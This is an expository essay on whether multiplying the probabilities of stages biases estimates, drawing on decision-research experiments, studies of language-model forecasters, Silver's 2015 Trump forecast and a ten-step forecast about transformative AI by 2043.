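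Tversky and Koehler reported that naming the parts of an event raised its judged probability and naming the parts of the alternative lowered it, as their main predictions implied. The estimates for the parts added up to more than the estimate for the whole, and the excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. This fits the heart question, where error rates were lower when people gave numbers out of 100.

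Support theory therefore implies that people will tend to give a higher probability when they are shown a list of routes to catastrophe than when they are asked directly. A chain of stages can have the opposite effect, because it draws attention to the points where the catastrophe might not happen. Suppose each of five stages really has a 10% chance of failing, so the catastrophe has a 59% chance of happening. If describing the obstacles leads people to give each stage a 15% chance of failing, their answer drops to 44%.

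But splitting an estimate into stages doesn't always lower it. If a question asks only whether a stage will happen, without detailing either outcome, the theory gives no reason to expect a low figure. The judged probability of a stage should fall when several ways for it to fail are named, and rise when several ways for it to succeed are named. Yudkowsky's charge that Kaufman's model relied on unpacking fits this account, since Kaufman had listed ways cryonics could fail.

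Experienced professionals show the effect too. In medicine, Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) found that listing the ways a patient might survive raised the judged chance of survival. In a later experiment, 32 men who had experience planning searches estimated where a fictional lost person might be. Some first considered five ways the person could have left the search area, and they judged it more likely that the person had left than did those who first broke down the possibility that the person was still inside. Other researchers have found that naming the causes raises the judged likelihood of product failures, audit outcomes and trial verdicts.

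*From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) describes the effect as robust and reports that breaking a description into parts raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions. This result shows the same tendency in a related kind of judgement, since emissions are a quantity rather than a probability.

### When naming parts lowers the answer

Naming an event's parts doesn't always raise its judged probability. In an experiment by Hadjichristidis and colleagues (1999), students judged death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" to be less probable than death from "a natural cause", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

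Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples had no effect on the judged probability of the whole, while naming atypical ones lowered it. One explanation is that people judge a description mostly by the examples it names instead of those they would have thought of themselves. Someone who reads "natural cause" may think of heart disease or cancer. If the description names asthma and flu, which seem to account for fewer deaths, they may judge a natural cause less likely.

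People might give a lower probability for extinction "from a supervolcano, a gamma-ray burst or any other cause" than for extinction with no causes named. In a step-by-step estimate, mentioning far-fetched ways for a stage to fail might make the stage seem more likely to happen.

These results contradict what support theory says about naming examples within a single description. Earlier studies had several times found that this raised the judged probability, but follow-up experiments repeatedly failed to find an increase, even with typical examples. The results don't contradict the claim that separate judgements of the parts add up to too much. A long list of routes is therefore more likely to inflate an estimate if the analyst gives each route a number and adds them up than if she mentions the routes and asks for one overall figure.

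Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which separate judgements of all the possibilities added up to less than 100%. Some people judged how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others judged how likely it was that petrol freezes at the lower temperature. The two average answers added up to less than 100%. Macchi and colleagues attributed such results partly to differences in how people gather supporting evidence. Few people know much about these freezing points, so little comes to mind in favour of either answer. Estimates for obscure routes to catastrophe might also be too low for this reason.

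### Equal shares among the categories

The number of categories in a question can matter as well. Fox and Clemen (2005) described a tendency to give more equal shares to the listed categories than the evidence warrants. One simple way to write this is

q = (1 − w)p + w/n

Here p is the probability a person would otherwise give to a category, n is the number of categories, and w is the strength of the pull toward equal shares.

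Suppose a person would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, and w is 0.1. The table shows how her answer depends on the categories.

| Categories in the question | Total given to catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One for catastrophe, one for survival | 9.5% |
| Four kinds of catastrophe, one for survival | 12.5% |
| One for catastrophe, four kinds of survival | 6.5% |

The total judged probability of a catastrophe rises when the catastrophe is divided into more categories and falls when survival is. In a chain, the estimator usually judges one stage at a time, and each stage has only two categories, happening or not happening. With two categories, judgements are pulled toward 50%, and the formula is the same as the one for noisy judgement, so the effect distorts a chain in the same way.

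An experiment in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* shows how far judged probabilities can shift toward even odds. It used 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Beijing. For each quantity, one group named a value that they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of being too high. Another group saw the typical answers and judged the odds that each was too high. If the form of the question made no difference, they should have given odds of 9 to 1 one way or the other. Their median odds were 3 to 1, or 75% instead of 90%. In an estimate that multiplies six stages, lowering each from 90% to 75% would reduce the product from 53% to 18%. But the first group's answers had been too extreme, so the second group's more moderate odds weren't simply a mistake.

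### From cars and heart attacks to extinction

People judging everyday events can usually remember relevant cases. Tversky and Kahneman thought that when people can't remember any, they make some up and judge by how easily these come to mind. They asked people how many different committees of two, or of eight, could be formed from a group of ten. The median answers were 70 and 20, although the right answer is 45 for both. Committees of two are easier to picture, since a group of ten divides into five pairs.

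In the same way, someone planning an expedition may think it very dangerous after hearing vivid accounts of what could go wrong, or quite safe if the real dangers are hard to imagine. Direct estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on imagination, and can be too low or too high. Decomposed estimates depend on it too, because the analyst has to imagine both the routes to extinction and the obstacles to it.

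Familiarity with the subject reduced some errors but not others. Mechanics noticed missing branches better than other people, so people could be worse at noticing missing causes of catastrophes that nobody has experienced. But physicians made the conjunction error about as often as students, so the experiments give little reason to expect that expertise about pandemics or nuclear war would by itself prevent the error.

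People who publish estimates have advantages that most participants in the experiments lacked. They can take months, write down every part and combine the parts with a calculator. Statistical training helped participants when they could plainly see that one description included the other. It made no difference when they saw only one of the two descriptions, because nothing prompted them to apply the rule. Readers are often in that position when they see a single estimate of extinction risk, with one list of stages or routes and nothing to compare it with.

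## Experiments that compare step-by-step with direct estimates

Naming the parts of an event changes the probability people give it, but doesn't necessarily make their estimate better. To find out which method is more accurate, researchers asked some people for a direct estimate and others for estimates of the parts, then compared both sets of answers with the truth. Many of these experiments used quantities instead of probabilities, and most measured the size of the errors without showing whether the answers were too low or too high.

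### Guessing quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students up to five questions each. The hardest was how many postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent in for a chewing-gum contest. The right answer was 66.5 million. Some students guessed the total directly. Others estimated the area's population, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those who took part and the average number of cards each sent. Multiplying these four answers gave their estimate of the total.

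The researchers scored each estimate by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller. If the truth is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both score 5, so the scores don't show whether an estimate was too low or too high. Decomposition gave a lower median error in 11 of 13 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. It generally helped more on the harder questions. In one group, the median error for the nation's tobacco output fell from a factor of 103 to 2. The postcard estimates also improved but were still wrong by a factor of more than 100.

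The researchers had chosen parts that people were likely to know something about. When 11 students had to devise their own parts for two of the problems, they did worse than 11 who were given the parts, although the difference could easily have been due to chance. People who estimate the risk of extinction also have to devise their own parts.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that step-by-step estimation helps only when the answer is both extreme and uncertain. They expected people with no feel for extreme numbers to guess more ordinary ones, which would be too low when the answer is huge and too high when it is tiny, such as one in 10 million. Splitting the question into parts with more ordinary answers avoids the problem. The 1975 article misprinted the postcard total as 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the figure without questioning it, which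 shows how little feel people have for huge numbers.

They first reanalysed 15 problems from the 1975 study and a similar study from 1988. Decomposition reduced the error on all nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers. For six of these, the typical error fell from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. On the other six problems, decomposition made no difference overall.

They then recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and assigned them at random to direct or decomposed versions of ten new problems. The table shows the typical factor by which people were wrong, averaged with the geometric mean.

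| Quantity | Right answer | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inches around a half-dollar coin | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
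| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six large quantities, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong called the overall gain about 20-fold, but that figure is the median difference between the error factors. The median error factor fell from about 27 to about 8.5, roughly a threefold gain.

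On the four small quantities, decomposition made three estimates worse, and the one for Argentine immigrants much worse. People disagreed about each part of the immigrant problem as much as about the total, so splitting it replaced one hard question with several.

MacGregor and Armstrong's scores don show whether estimates were too high or too low, but the paper also gives the range that contained the middle half of the answers, which can be compared with the right answers. At least three quarters of the direct estimates were too low for the area of the US, car accidents and trousers, and at least three quarters of the step-by-step estimates were too high for shoes, wheat and Argentine immigrants.

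So multiplying doesn't always give too low an answer. But a breakdown of a quantity often starts with a large number, such as a population, and takes small shares of it. If people overestimate small shares, the total will be too high, just as it is for a chain of unlikely stages. These problems are much weaker evidence about chains of likely stages, where estimates that shrink toward the middle lower the product.

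People were overconfident with both methods. Those who worked through the parts expected 33% of their estimates to be within 10% of the truth, but only 9% were. For direct estimates, the expected share was 39% and the actual share was 11%.

Language models also tend to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models and found this pattern in all of them, with overestimates giving way to underestimates at around two million. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, because the model made much the same mistake each time. The study didn't compare decomposed with direct estimates, but its results fit MacGregor and Armstrong's explanation of why direct guesses fail.

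### Averaging over cases

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested a method that produces probabilities. In two experiments, graduate business students judged 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and by way of a related event. The calculation for the second approach adds a term for cases in which the related event is true to a term for cases in which it is false, the same form Ord and colleagues used for sound and flawed arguments.

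Suppose someone wonders whether a foreign city has more than a million inhabitants. She thinks there is a 70% chance it is the capital. If it is, she puts the chance of more than a million inhabitants at 80%, and if it isn't, at 30%. Her combined answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65%.

The students' conditioned answers were more accurate than their direct ones, measured by the squared gap between the probability and the truth. They were also more consistent when the students retook the questionnaire. Kleinmuntz and colleagues said the calculation reduced random error and made overly extreme answers less common.

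A chain of required stages would include only the first term, which is 56% in the example. The full calculation averages 80% and 30%, weighted by how likely each case is, so the answer must lie between them, whereas the product of a chain's stages can be lower than every one of them. The success of conditioned assessment is therefore evidence for dividing a question into cases, but not for multiplying a long list of stages. A reduction in extreme answers also does not show that the direct estimates were generally too high or too low.

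Averaging doesn't remove much random error when the weights are themselves guesses. If each of the three judgements about the city has an independent error of about 10 percentage points, the combined answer has an error of about 9. Because the gap between 80% and 30% is 50 points, half of any error in the probability that the city is the capital carries over into the answer. If the population question depended entirely on whether the city was the capital, all of that error would carry over.

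### A shortage of tests on yes-or-no events

In 2006, Lawrence, Goodwin, O'Connor and Önkal reviewed 25 years of research on forecasting by judgement and found surprisingly little on decomposition, with only a few studies comparing decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. In one, people forecast a series of figures more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random part separately. In another, separate estimates of the effects of several special events on a series were more accurate than one estimate of their combined effect. Many other proposals for decomposition relied on what the reviewers called "an act of faith", or on the argument that a written breakdown makes a forecast easier to defend.

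The review repeated a warning from Goodwin and Wright (1993) that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the component judgements are more complex or less familiar than the original question, or if there are so many that people get tired. Both problems could affect estimates of extinction. For the last step of an estimate for pandemics, people might have to judge how governments would behave after a kind of collapse that nobody has seen.

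The blogger niplav (2024), who quoted the review at length, pointed out that splitting a sales trend into components is very different from multiplying probabilities to forecast a yes-or-no event, and concluded that the evidence for multiplying was weak. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, replied that the evidence against multiplying looked equally weak. niplav agreed to change the title but still counted the conceptual arguments as decent evidence against multiplying. Another commenter thought the answer had to be "it depends", partly because every breakdown ends in parts that somebody has to estimate directly.

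niplav proposed a small experiment to settle the matter. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, choosing at random whether to multiply stages or to forecast in some other way. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. The proposal left open exactly what the control forecasts should involve, and niplav ran the first test on a language model instead of people.

### Tests on language models

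The test used GPT-4 and 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with answers that became known after the model's training. In one prompt, GPT-4 was asked only for a probability. In the other, it was asked to list the factors necessary and sufficient for a "yes", estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiply the results. The second prompt included a worked example about buying bread, in which remembering to go, having a working car, finding the bakery open and finding bread on the shelf had a combined probability of 47%.

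niplav had been 75% confident that direct forecasts would win, but the multiplied ones did much better. Their average log score was −0.206, compared with −0.439 for the direct forecasts. This score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened, so a perfect forecaster would score zero. niplav still guessed that multiplying pushes answers toward zero, but now thought that the extra thought it prompts more than makes up for this.

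Extra reasoning could explain the whole result, because the direct prompt told the model not to explain its answer. A fairer control would let the model reason freely and then give one overall probability. niplav suggested such a test and gave free reasoning a 55% chance of beating multiplication.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) came close to making that comparison. They registered their analysis in advance and gave four models from 2024 the same 100 yes-or-no questions, using a plain prompt and 37 variations. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

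| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 46.0% | 16.7 points |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 45.6% | 17.2 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | 43.5% | 17.2 points |

None of these changes in accuracy was statistically significant. The two decomposition prompts made forecasts more extreme but hardly changed the average, so they did not generally lower forecasts toward zero. The experiment scored only the model's final answer, however the model reached it, so the result applies to suggesting decomposition and may not apply to multiplying the probabilities of a fixed list of stages.

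A larger experiment found a small gain from a looser kind of decomposition. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote three to five informative subquestions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. One model researched and forecast the subquestions, and another read the results before answering the main question. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. But the forecasts with subquestions also drew on more research, some of it done two days later, and the final model did not have to multiply probabilities.

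The proposed experiment with four forecasters could not have detected such a small difference. With 35 forecasts per method, and scores that vary as much as those in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.04 or more over a quarter of the time.

Better scores also don't rule out a downward bias. In the full set of about 1,500 questions from which Bosse and colleagues drew their 500, only 29% of the events happened, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%. A forecaster who said 40% every time would have a Brier score of about 0.218. Saying 30% every time would improve it to 0.206, a bigger gain than the subquestions brought, even though the forecaster would have no insight into which events would happen. A method that lowered every forecast could therefore look more accurate simply because most of the events didn't happen.

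### Whether models agree with their own chains

Researchers can also ask a model for P(A), P(B|A) and P(A and B), then check whether the first two multiply to give the third. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked for each probability in a separate query, so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. They measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities, and counted it as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

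By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 41% of the two-event checks based on questions from forecasting sites and 66% of those based on news articles. For chains of three events, the figures were 30% and 54%. The guaranteed profit doesn't show which answer was higher, so we can't tell from these results whether the model's step-by-step estimates were lower than its direct ones.

Models that broke the chain rule less tended to forecast better, with a correlation as high as 0.92 between inconsistency and the Brier score. This may simply be because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy other rules of probability, accuracy didn't reliably improve. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success by training a second model to read the reasoning behind conflicting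 forecasts and reconcile them. The second model improved the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 9%, but the rules it enforced didn't include the chain rule.

Recent models rarely rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone. *OptimismBench* (2026) found this mistake in 0% to 10% of English test items across five models. A model can avoid it and still give a direct estimate that contradicts its step-by-step one. If a model gives A a probability of 60%, and B a probability of 50% once A has happened, then the probability of both is 30%. A direct estimate of 55% for both would still pass the test, because it is below the 60% for A.

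*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured both accuracy and the direction of error, using problems with exact answers. In some problems, a claim was true only if all its parts were true, such as an invented publisher having its offices in a certain building and publishing a certain author. The model read reports from sources of varying reliability, then judged how likely the whole claim was, how likely one linking part was, and how likely the whole claim would be if that part were true or false. The whole claim must be false if the part is false, so the correct calculation is a two-stage chain that multiplies the probability of the part by the probability of the whole claim given that part. In one problem, these were 49% and 94%, which multiply to about 46%.

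The gap between direct and decomposed estimates differed in direction across the seven models. On claims of this kind, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its decomposed ones, by the equivalent of 5 or 6 percentage points near the middle of the scale when the problem stated every probability. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers tended to be lower, by about 8 points when the problem used only words such as "usually". These averages come from chains and also from comparisons that split the question by whether a source was careful or careless. Still, they show no sign of a bias shared by all the models.

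Across all the problems with a hidden fact to infer, decomposition came closer to the truth than the direct answer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. When the two answers were far apart, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the decomposed answer was usually worse for Haiku. The choice of method made little difference for the most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whose two answers differed by less than two percentage points on average.

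These problems were easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because their text contained all the evidence the model needed. Potash also excluded problems with answers below 10% or above 90%. The experiment therefore didn't cover very small probabilities, where MacGregor and Armstrong expected direct guesses to be too high and decomposition to help most.

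## Step-by-step forecasts checked against events

Forecasters seldom publish their steps and numbers before an event, so few step-by-step forecasts can be checked against a known outcome. The most famous of these failed, and critics of the method have relied on it ever since.

### Silver's six stages

In August 2015, Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. There were 17 main candidates, and nobody had voted. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages in Silver's estimate. Trump had to outlast a crowded free-for-all, withstand heightened scrutiny, do well in Iowa and New Hampshire, survive the winnowing of the field, accumulate delegates, and get through an "endgame" in which party leaders might try to stop him. According to Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage,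 which multiplies to a little under 2%.

Anyone could have checked these numbers that August. If all 17 candidates had faced six stages at even odds, their chances would have added up to only 27%. One of them was almost certain to win, so the average chance had to be about 6%. Even odds at every stage were therefore a harsh judgement of Trump rather than a neutral starting point, though Silver may have had good reason to rate him below average.

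Silver revised the figure several times before the voting began. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes him as listing estimates of 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December, and 12% to 13% in early January. By January, Trump had passed at most two stages, which would have left four at 50% each, or a 6% chance, on the August numbers. Silver's January estimate was about twice that, so he had either learned something besides the fact that Trump was still in the race, or set the later stages too low in August. Once Trump had passed four stages, the August numbers implied a 25% chance, while Yudkowsky reported that prediction markets gave 74%.

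In May 2016, Silver published an account of what had gone wrong. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him as writing, "We didn't just get unlucky". He thought the main fault was probably that the early forecasts didn't come from a statistical model. He wrote that history did make Trump an underdog, but that there were too few past contests to justify such a low number. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes a passage in which he called 2% or 5% too low and said that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate.

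Modest errors at each stage can compound into a large error in the total. If six stages each have a true probability of 70%, the total is about 12%. Estimating each stage at 50% gives a total of about 1.6%, which is more than seven times too low.

Silver also traced the mistake to the 2012 campaign, when he accused experts of overconfidence for dismissing the candidate Herman Cain. Cain dropped out a month later, and Silver said he over-learned the lesson and became the overconfident expert himself. Morris (2016) notes that Silver and his team had compared Trump to Cain and to Michele Bachmann, another candidate whose support had faded. Ten years later, in *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, Silver called the forecast the biggest mistake of his career. He blamed a fixed story about populist candidates and a small sample, since the modern nomination system dates only from about 1972.

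None of this attributes the error to multiplying the probabilities. In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) complained that Silver had cited political factors and the difficulty of the analysis without explaining why his model was flawed. According to Scientific American's summary, they thought his mistake was treating the stages as independent. For example, by the endgame, the chance that party leaders could stop Trump was far below 50%.

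Both explanations could be true, but they have different implications for the method. If Silver ignored dependence, the chain caused the error. If he began with a settled belief that candidates like Trump always fade, the chain may only have expressed that belief in numbers, and a direct estimate would have been low too. Many commentators dismissed Trump without multiplying probabilities. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model and argued that the data had long pointed toward Trump. We don't know what Silver would have estimated in August 2015 without listing the stages, so we can't tell from his case how much of the error came from the decomposition.

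### What one surprise can show

Even if 2% was correct, Trump would have won one time in fifty. His victory was six times as likely if the chance was 12% as if it was 2%, which is some evidence against Silver's number. It is much weaker evidence against the method, because critics chose the example after they knew the outcome.

Suppose forecasters publish accurate step-by-step estimates of 2% for each of fifty independent events. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the events happens. Critics will remember any that happen, and the others will attract no attention. A famous failure is therefore likely whether or not step-by-step estimates are generally too low.

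Detecting a bias requires forecasts fixed in advance, and many of them if the probabilities are small. If 200 independent forecasts of 2% are well calibrated, about four of the events will happen, and there is roughly a 5% chance that eight or more will. If the true probabilities are all 4%, twice the forecast, the expected number is eight. A researcher who required at least eight events before declaring a bias would miss this twofold error almost half the time.

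A step-by-step forecast can be checked earlier and in more detail than a single estimate of the final outcome, because its stages can resolve before the outcome does. Silver's estimates implied a 6% chance that Trump would pass the first four stages. He had passed them by March 2016, so the estimates already looked doubtful before the party had chosen a nominee.

### Transformative AI by 2043

A more recent forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), has ten steps and a much longer horizon. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered it in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They counted artificial general intelligence (AGI) as transformative only if it could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

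| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
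| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five steps alone give 1.1%, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 38%.

Readers soon objected that the forecast committed the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had conditioned each step on the ones before it, so the objection had to be that they hadn't adjusted the later steps enough. If AI already learned faster than people and worked for less than $25 an hour, it could help design robots and chip factories, and investors would have very strong reasons to fund both. Someone who fully accounted for this might put the fourth and fifth steps at 90% each instead of 60% and 46%. That change alone would raise the total to 1.2%.

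Another objection concerns the robots. AI that could do every desk job might transform the economy before anyone built good robotic hands. This doesn't make the product wrong, because the definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable tasks, but it does mean that 0.4% shouldn't be read as the probability that AI will have large effects on the world.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defended their answer partly by arguing that a total above 10% would require probabilities that feel unreasonably high. Ten steps at about 79% each give a total of about 10%. Whether 79% is unreasonable depends on the step, and Yudkowsky warned about the feeling that a series of such numbers must be overconfident.

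The forecast hasn't resolved, and the evidence available in 2026 bears on some steps more than others. Some evidence on the first step, which is about algorithms, comes from forecasting, a valuable mental task on which people and AI systems compete directly. In Metaculus's continuing comparison, the best human forecasters were still ahead of every individual AI system in May 2026, but the systems had been improving steadily. Such results are weak evidence about the third step, whose 16% estimate lowers the product most, because that step is about price. An impressive performance that costs thousands of dollars an hour would support the first step without settling the third.

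Each year without a derailment raises the forecast only slightly. If the danger from all five derailments is spread evenly over twenty years, three years without one would raise the chance of avoiding them all from 38% to 44%, and the overall forecast from 0.4% to just under 0.5%.

### Chains that nobody argues about

An estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of each step can be low and still be right. A new drug has to pass three phases of human trials and then win regulatory approval. In *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, reported that about 52% of drugs in the first phase moved to the second, 29% of those in the second moved to the third, and 58% of those in the third reached an application. Regulators approved 91% of the applications. Multiplying these rates gives about 8%,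 so a company that gave its new drug an even chance of approval because each step looked passable would be far too optimistic.

These figures are counts, like the conversion funnels Kaufman cited in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, so they support multiplying the probabilities of the stages but don't show that people can guess those probabilities accurately.

Step-by-step estimates that are too high are hard to notice. If a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps and gets 10% for an event whose true probability is 1%, the event usually won't happen and she will look sensible. If she gets 1% when the right answer is 10%, the event will sometimes happen and she will be publicly embarrassed. People remember those cases, so low estimates seem like the more common error, whether or not they are.

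Forecasting tournaments could supply a fairer sample. ForecastBench, an automated contest for AI forecasters, already generates questions about whether two events will both happen (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*). When the two events are largely unrelated, though, forecasters can simply multiply the two probabilities, so these questions don't test the harder task of judging how likely one event is if the other has occurred.

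### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

Tournaments do provide indirect evidence about shrinkage toward the middle. If stated probabilities are generally too close to 50%, then moving them outward should improve their scores. A common way to do this raises the odds to a power. With p as the stated probability and q as the adjusted one,

q ÷ (1 − q) = [p ÷ (1 − p)]ᵃ

When a is above 1, every forecast except 50% becomes more extreme. The table uses 1.5.

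| Stated | Adjusted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 98.8% |

Jonathan Baron and colleagues found in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) that averages of many people's forecasts matched events better after this adjustment. Their first reason for adjusting is random error, which pulls the average toward 50%, much as in the noise model described earlier.

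Their other reason is that forecasters can hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Each forecaster was right to stop at 70% given what she knew, but the average is too low given what they know together.

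Step-by-step estimates usually come from one person or one small team, so it matters why pooled forecasts need to be moved toward 0% or 100%. To the extent that they need it because forecasters hold different information, the adjustment isn't evidence that individuals keep their own probabilities too close to 50%. Baron and colleagues pointed out that random error near the ends of the scale doesn't distort the median the way it distorts the mean. So when the median forecast also needs to be moved outward, differences in information are the likelier explanation.

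AI systems provide more direct evidence that individual forecasters shift their estimates toward 50%. Alur and colleagues found this pattern in language models, and describe a typical case in which a model gives 60% when 85% would be right. Even when an outcome is certain, a model will often give 95%, with the explanation that unexpected things might happen. Alur and colleagues think this hedging probably comes from training models to give answers people approve of.

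Alur and colleagues' system runs several agents that research a question separately, uses a supervising model to resolve their disagreements, and then adjusts the final number by Platt scaling. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one constant and adds another, both fitted to forecasts whose outcomes are known. Alur and colleagues showed mathematically that this is the same as the formula above when the added constant is zero. On ForecastBench, the complete system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, a difference that was not statistically significant.

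The adjustment accounts for only a small part of such scores. In two quarterly Metaculus tournaments in 2025, Platt scaling improved AI systems' scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016. It also improved the score of a system that Phan and colleagues built in 2024 from 0.0999 to 0.0934 on 177 past questions. That beat the human crowd's 0.0952, but the crowd's forecasts hadn't been adjusted in the same way, and the system did less well on a different set of questions.

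### Stages, totals and rare events

Applying this finding to a chain raises the estimate if each stage is adjusted and can lower it if only the total is adjusted. Six stages of 80% have a product of 26%. Adjusting each stage to 89% raises the product to 49%, while adjusting only the total lowers it to 17%. Tournament evidence comes mostly from whole questions, so it supports adjusting the total more directly than adjusting the stages. Adjusting the stages also requires assuming that forecasts by people and models are hedged for a stage in an argument as they are for a tournament question.

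Adjusting the stages also would not raise either of the two forecasts above. Silver's six stages were all at 50%, which the formula leaves unchanged, and adjusting his total instead would have lowered it from 2% to 0.3%, further from what he later thought right. For the ten steps to transformative AI, the adjustment raises the likelier steps but lowers the 16% step to 8%, and the total falls from 0.4% to about 0.3%. If these forecasts are too low, the cause must be something other than a general habit of hedging, such as failing to imagine how success at one step would change the next.

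Conditional judgements are also hard to score, because a forecast of what happens after four unlikely steps can be checked only if all four occur. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own numbers imply about a 1 in 43 chance that the first four steps all happen, so their 46% estimate for the growth of chips and power will probably never be fairly tested. Tournament organisers usually cancel a conditional question when its condition fails, so the questions that get scored mostly have conditions that were fairly likely to begin with. Those are the easy cases, because forecasters don't have to imagine a very different world.

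An adjustment fitted to ordinary tournament questions is also hard to check for very rare events. If a is 1.5, it changes a 1% forecast to 0.1%, but few tournaments contain enough 1% forecasts to show whether 0.1% is better. People who have no feel for tiny numbers may say 1% about something with a one-in-a-million chance, and the adjusted forecast of 0.1% is still a thousand times too high. Where a very low forecast depends on an argument that may be flawed, as in the collider case, the same adjustment makes the error worse by lowering the forecast further.

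Builders of AI forecasters have run into this danger. Among the prizewinners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 38% limited how extreme their systems' probabilities could be, and those that did tended to score better. A single near-certain forecast on a misread question can erase a season's gains. Such a limit helps the score on ordinary questions, but it also makes the system overstate any risk smaller than the limit. A system that can't go below 1% would put a sequence of three one-in-a-thousand stages at one in a million, when the right answer is one in a billion.

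### Breaking questions down in the Good Judgment Project

The best-known advice for decomposition comes from the Good Judgment Project. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and the journalist Dan Gardner described how its most accurate members broke hard questions into parts they could research or estimate, and recommended that others do the same.

One of their examples shows that breaking a question down needn't lower the estimate. The project asked whether Swiss or French investigators would find raised levels of the radioactive element polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The superforecaster Bill Flack asked what it would take for the answer to be yes, where many people would have asked whether Israel had poisoned him. He first checked whether polonium could still be detectable after so many years. Then he listed ways it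 could have got there, including poisoning by Arafat's Palestinian enemies and contamination of the body after death. He also noticed that a positive result from either team would be enough. The Swiss team reported raised levels.

Flack's breakdown had a necessary first step followed by several possible routes to a yes, unlike a list of six steps that must all happen. This structure guarded against leaving out alternatives, and each route he added raised the estimated probability of a yes.

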